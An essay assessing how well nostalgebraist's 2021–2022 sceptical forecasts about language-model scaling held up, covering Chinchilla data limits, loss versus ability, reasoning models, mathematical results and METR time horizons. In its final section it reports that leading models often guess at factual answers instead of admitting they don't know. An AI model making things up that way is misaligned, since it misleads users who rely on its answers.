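nostalgebraist took up the new formula in July 2022, in a LessWrong post called *chinchilla's wild implications*. Its main complaint was that developers had neglected data. They had competed to build enormous models while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens, and their papers were so vague about text that it was hard to tell how much more existed. nostalgebraist pooled the known corpora and got about 3.2 trillion tokens.

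According to the published formula, even an infinitely large model trained on all of that data would stay 0.13 nats above the irreducible loss. nostalgebraist now thought it less likely that language models would lead to general intelligence. This objection differs from the one in the 2021 essay, where nostalgebraist accepted that loss could keep falling but doubted that it would matter much. The 2024 refit weakens the newer objection by reducing the gap to 0.056 nats.

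Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, argued that the shortage of data should make people expect faster progress in language models. The models had become impressive despite using data far less efficiently than people do, so they had room to improve. In the same way, if you learn that a runner reached the halfway point of a marathon in a good time with her shoelaces untied, you should expect her to speed up. A commenter called Paradiddle objected that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, but nobody knew how to make a language model learn from as little text as a person does. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, went further than nostalgebraist and thought the existing approach clearly couldn't scale to general intelligence, for the same reason.

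Paradiddle's objection seems right about the timing. The human example shows that better data efficiency is possible, but not how long it would take to find.

### What a small reduction in loss is worth

All the losses in this discussion are close to each other and to 1.69, which can make it seem that language models had almost nothing left to learn. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked about this, nostalgebraist replied that the ability gained from a given reduction in loss changes as models improve. Gwern had argued in 2020 that the last small reductions add the most ability.

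Experiments on images gave this some support. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* describes models that first learned to predict small images pixel by pixel and then learned to classify them. Beyond about 10 million parameters, their prediction loss seemed close to its floor, but their classification error kept falling along the same straight trend as they grew. The paper's explanation is that much of the important information lies in the "last few bits".

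Chinchilla is a good example in language. Its predicted loss was less than 3% below Gopher's, but its score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. Professional forecasters had expected 63.4% by the middle of 2023. The gains were uneven, which fits nostalgebraist's forecast about abstract reasoning. Chinchilla did much better in subjects such as law and international relations, but slightly worse in formal logic and college mathematics. It also did worse on separate tests of mathematical induction and logical arguments. I think this is weak evidence, since some of these tests are small and Chinchilla improved at school mathematics.

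Lower loss doesn't always mean a better model. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023) mentions two models from Google's PaLM 2 project that were trained with equal computation. The model with 9.5 billion parameters had the lower loss, but the one with 16.1 billion did better on practical tasks. So how much a drop in loss improves a model depends on how the developer lowers the loss, as well as on how low it already is.

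### How the data limit turned out

Nardo estimated that if 3.2 trillion tokens were a hard cap, developers who followed the Chinchilla advice would run out of text in December 2023, assuming budgets kept growing at the same rate. Commenters on both 2022 posts suggested ways around such a limit, including training on private messages, video and text written by the models themselves. ESRogs, commenting on Nardo's post, expected model-written text to become the main solution, as long as something checked it before training. ESRogs compared this to AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself.

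The cap turned out to be far too low. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly five times nostalgebraist's pool. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. nostalgebraist had added up only the corpora that researchers had described in print, and had complained at the time that nobody knew how much other data there was.

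These figures are also higher than the Chinchilla ratio implies. Llama 3's smallest version was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The ratio minimizes only the cost of training, but a company with many users also pays to run the model, so it can save money by training a small model for longer. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* describes a developer who reaches the same loss with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 2.8 billion by spending 16% more on training. The savings from running the smaller model cover that extra cost after it has processed about 140 billion tokens for users.

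Developers can train on more tokens than they have by repeating text. Hoffmann and colleagues had already gone through Wikipedia 3.4 times while training Chinchilla. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over the same text are about as good as fresh text, although further repetition eventually stops helping. Four passes over 15 trillion tokens of distinct text would therefore be about as good as 60 trillion fresh tokens.

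Generated text is harder to assess because it changes what a model learns as well as how much. Ordinary web text contains very little advanced mathematics, so a model has to learn a lot about gossip and forum habits before it learns much of the mathematics. Developers now pay people to write out solutions to difficult problems, and use models to produce more examples. This can make a model much better at mathematics without much change in its loss on ordinary text. The Chinchilla formula doesn't account for this improvement because it assumes a fixed mixture of text.

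Applying the 2024 refit to the largest Llama 3 model gives a rough idea of how far ordinary pretraining has gone, though the refit doesn't strictly apply because Meta used different text and a different tokenizer. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 66 times as much computation as training Chinchilla. The refit predicts a loss 0.075 nats above the irreducible level, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla. The irreducible level has a standard error of about 0.03 nats, so how much further loss can fall is still quite uncertain.

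## Whether larger models gained new abilities, from GPT-4 to 2026

We can now check the enthusiasts' fourth step, the claim that affordable reductions in loss make models noticeably smarter, against five years of new models. But developers changed much more than size in those years, so a smarter model isn't necessarily evidence about scale.

### Does lower loss predict better scores?

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks published in 2022, let researchers see how scores on each task change with model size. In *gpt-4 prediction*, a Tumblr post from the end of 2022, nostalgebraist wrote that scaling up could affect a score in almost any way, though it rarely made it worse. Some scores rose smoothly, some stayed at zero and then shot up, and some were flat at every size. Even large models were sensitive to irrelevant changes of wording. Abilities also appeared in an odd order,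 with GPT-3 needing more scale for simple arithmetic than for skilled translation between many languages. This was a change from the 2021 essay, where nostalgebraist attributed apparent jumps almost entirely to how people measure ability.

Researchers still argue about whether sudden jumps in ability come from how tests are scored. Suppose the right answer has five tokens, and a larger model raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 90%. The score rises from 50% to 90% if the test gives credit for each token, but from about 3% to 59% if it requires the whole answer. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that changing the scoring smooths out some jumps but not others. A jump caused by scoring can still matter, because some answers, such as phone numbers, are useless if any part is wrong.

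Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had modeled error rate as ε − k·e^(−γL), where L is loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores jumped, bounced around, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse as loss improved. The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On one question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured it on computer code.

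This suggests that a particular ability is hard to forecast from loss. It is weaker evidence about large models, because a trend can be missed when only a narrow range of small models is tested. Scores on one reading test showed no trend in a set of models with up to a billion parameters, but they did in another set with a wider range of losses.

Averages over many subjects seem easier to forecast. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, Stephen McAleese estimated its loss from its likely training budget, then used a line fitted to earlier models to predict its score on the MMLU exam questions. The forecast of 79.4% was too low. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. McAleese considered the forecast fairly accurate, but a commenter objected that it implied about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave. McAleese had assumed about a quarter of the computation that GPT-4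 apparently used, which probably explains part of the miss.

### "It won't be very useful"

nostalgebraist refused to make forecasts of this kind. Morse code was a tempting example, since no GPT model could read it and it seemed a safe answer to the question of what GPT-4 still wouldn't manage. But nostalgebraist expected some model to crack it eventually, and had no reason to think that this would take more scale than GPT-4's.

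*gpt-4 prediction* forecast that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". It expected businesses to use GPT-4 about as much as GPT-3 for at least a year after its release, and for roughly the same things, mostly marketing copy and some help with coding. The prediction would be wrong if GPT-4 wrote publishable novels or did everything a junior programmer does.

The reason nostalgebraist gave was that people didn't know how to use the models well, not that the models lacked scale. nostalgebraist compared OpenAI to a company that discovers nuclear fission and then sells access to a reactor with thousands of mysterious knobs, and argued that if people knew how to get the most out of GPT-3, it would already be more useful than GPT-4 was going to be in 2023. nostalgebraist also didn't expect much help from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce more of the kind of output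 that people grade highly. The resulting model plays the part of an imaginary assistant. nostalgebraist thought this would attract new users but wouldn't show an ordinary company what the model was good for.

nostalgebraist also named a test. OpenAI expected dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024, and barring some unusual cases, either that would happen or the prediction would come true, but not both. Reuters had reported the company's projection as $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. Its actual revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, so the prediction failed its own test badly.

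The post predicted the kind of use better than the amount. A year after GPT-4's release, no business could give it all the work of a junior programmer, and much of OpenAI's money came from individuals paying for ChatGPT. The assistant character that ChatGPT plays turned out to be an excellent way for people to discover uses on their own. The post's mistake was about products, and it is weak evidence about whether lower loss makes a model smarter.

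### Better models with the same loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that help separate the effect of scale from other causes of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss, which it calls log-perplexity, of 13 OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 onward. The loss was measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code, held out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

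GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives their scores on a general measure of capability as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. o3 is a reasoning model, meaning that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write out long working before it answers. The best score by any model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Reasoning models arrived at roughly that time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and also credited reasoning models.

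The flat stretch of the curve may partly reflect a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token would hide some real progress. This change would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, since both models came after it.

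GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the closest to a test of scale alone, because OpenAI made it much larger than its predecessors but didn't train it to reason at length. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, OpenAI reported 37% for GPT-4.5, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Scale helped a lot with mathematical reasoning, but reinforcement learning helped far more.

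Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, but that doesn't mean scaling had stopped working. Developers had a better use for the money in post-training, which by one rough estimate was about 30 times more efficient at the margin in 2025. This advantage may not last. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that year that reinforcement learning had been cheap to scale up only because it started as a tiny part of the training budget.

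"Larger" is also a poor description of how the newest models differ from the old ones. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. That limit is about 320 times the computation used to train GPT-3, and less than five times a common estimate for GPT-4.

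Better text accounts for some of the improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public text, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on every combination. The newer text improved the models as much as using 12 times as much computation, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times as much. Their largest training run used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, and their tests were fairly easy, so the ratio could be quite different for frontier models.

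This gives nostalgebraist a possible defense, because the enthusiasts' argument was about lowering loss with more computation and data, and much of the improvement in models after GPT-4 came from other methods. But nostalgebraist's forecast was about future language models, with no exception for those that developers improved in other ways.

### Reasoning models and the missing critic

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is very close to what nostalgebraist meant by ecological evaluation, and o3 is some of the best evidence that language models could do more than prompting had shown. According to Pachocki, methods like reinforcement learning mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and later training as giving the model access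 to it.

If that is right, nostalgebraist was correct about hidden abilities but badly underestimated how much was hidden, because a model with roughly GPT-4o's loss already had most of what it needed to do the mathematics that o3 can do. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have created the abilities. Pretraining loss can't show which explanation is right, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

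Reasoning models also confirm the argument that GPT needed a critic, since raw prediction without self-criticism was much worse at hard problems. But the same transformer can do both the predicting and the criticizing.

The doubt about search and recursion has held up less well. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in a row before it produces a token. But it can write an intermediate result into the text, read it back, and use its layers again. It may still be bad at search within a single pass through its layers, though this matters much less if it can search by writing out the steps.

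*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues (2025), directly tests how small errors build up over long tasks. The researchers gave models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the models only had to carry out many simple steps. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, even when the small ones were almost perfect at a single step, as janus's calculation predicts. But models also became more likely to make new mistakes when their input contained their earlier ones. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but having them reason before each answer did. nostalgebraist's complaint that GPT has to continue from its own bad arguments therefore described a real weakness.

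### The steep fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's loss then began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and at a rate of 0.156 a year from February, about seven times as fast.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists three points on the curve. The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token:

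| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

The small difference between 40% and 47% compounds with each token. Over a 100-token passage with these average losses, the third model gives the correct text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does. The table fits gwern's expectation that small reductions in loss near the bottom of the curve would matter a lot, but it doesn't prove it, because the third model also benefited from several years of progress in reinforcement learning.

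General ability apparently didn't improve faster when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall after a flat period. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note on this mismatch. Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long output. Progress in that skill could have raised scores while loss was flat, and falling loss could then have kept them rising without any visible change in the trend.

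gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane account of the loss curve. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in 2026 it fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this reading the steep part is mostly catching up. Anthropic's figures give it some support, because the company's loss kept falling before 2026 and sped up less clearly afterwards. Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

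The evidence for the fourth step therefore doesn't fully support either side. Abilities grew for years while the loss of OpenAI's models stayed flat, and when the loss dropped, general measures of ability didn't visibly rise faster. Loss clearly isn't a complete measure of ability, but it still matters, because the most impressive results came from the models with the lowest loss.

### Abstract reasoning

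nostalgebraist's clearest prediction was that language models would stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and that little would come of it. Mathematics is a good test because it is abstract and other people can check the results.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In December, Techkoll reported, OpenAI announced that a model had also disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous open problem about the shapes of spaces.

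These results refute the prediction in its plain sense. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that transformers mostly average over stored text. The model can't have memorized its disproof of the conjecture, because nobody had disproved it before. It presumably drew on a lot of memorized mathematics, as a human mathematician would, but it had to combine that knowledge in a way that people had missed in 80 years of trying.

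The prediction that "little will come of it" was wrong, but some of the reasoning behind it can be defended. A model trained by reinforcement learning to search and criticize is arguably no longer a language model in the 2021 sense, and nostalgebraist did allow that language models might become parts of an AGI.

Long practical tasks show a similar change. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

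Models have been weaker at work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is much easier to apply to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, than to choosing a research direction.

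Thane Ruthenis expected something like this in *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast posted on LessWrong in March 2025. Ruthenis thought that reinforcement learning would make models reliable at the kinds of task they trained on but would not carry over well to others, and that no known approach would lead to AGI. The gap on judgment tasks fits the first prediction. But models are also improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks, and famous open conjectures are very different from exercises with an answer key. The sceptical position has moved a long way since 2021, when abstract reasoning was supposed to be the models' weakness. It is now among their strongest abilities, at least when somebody can check the proof.

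### Senseless failures

nostalgebraist's other checkable claim was that larger models would still make senseless mistakes, only less often. This one has held up much better.

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Ord suggested extending it to other success rates by assuming that a model has the same chance of going wrong in every hour of a task. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. With a one-hour horizon, the 99% figure is under a minute. Real tasks aren't this uniform, but the calculation shows how a model can sometimes complete several days' work and still be unreliable on tasks that take an afternoon. On the same assumption, the increase from one hour to 27 means the error rate per hour fell by a factor of 27, which shows how much a model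 can gain by making errors less often.

Models also still make things up. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model that can't answer a factual question correctly guesses rather than admit it doesn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting is 59%. In the firm's October tests, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rates cover only questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a model that knows more can have a higher rate and still make fewer mistakes overall.

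Leading models released within a few months of each other differ by a factor of almost 15 in how often they guess, which suggests that guessing depends heavily on what developers reward. If it were simply noise that scale removes, the strongest models should all do it rarely. Inventing a fact also isn't quite the same failure as bringing Dumbledore back to life in the hospital wing, because a model can guess sensibly, and many of these wrong answers are probably plausible.
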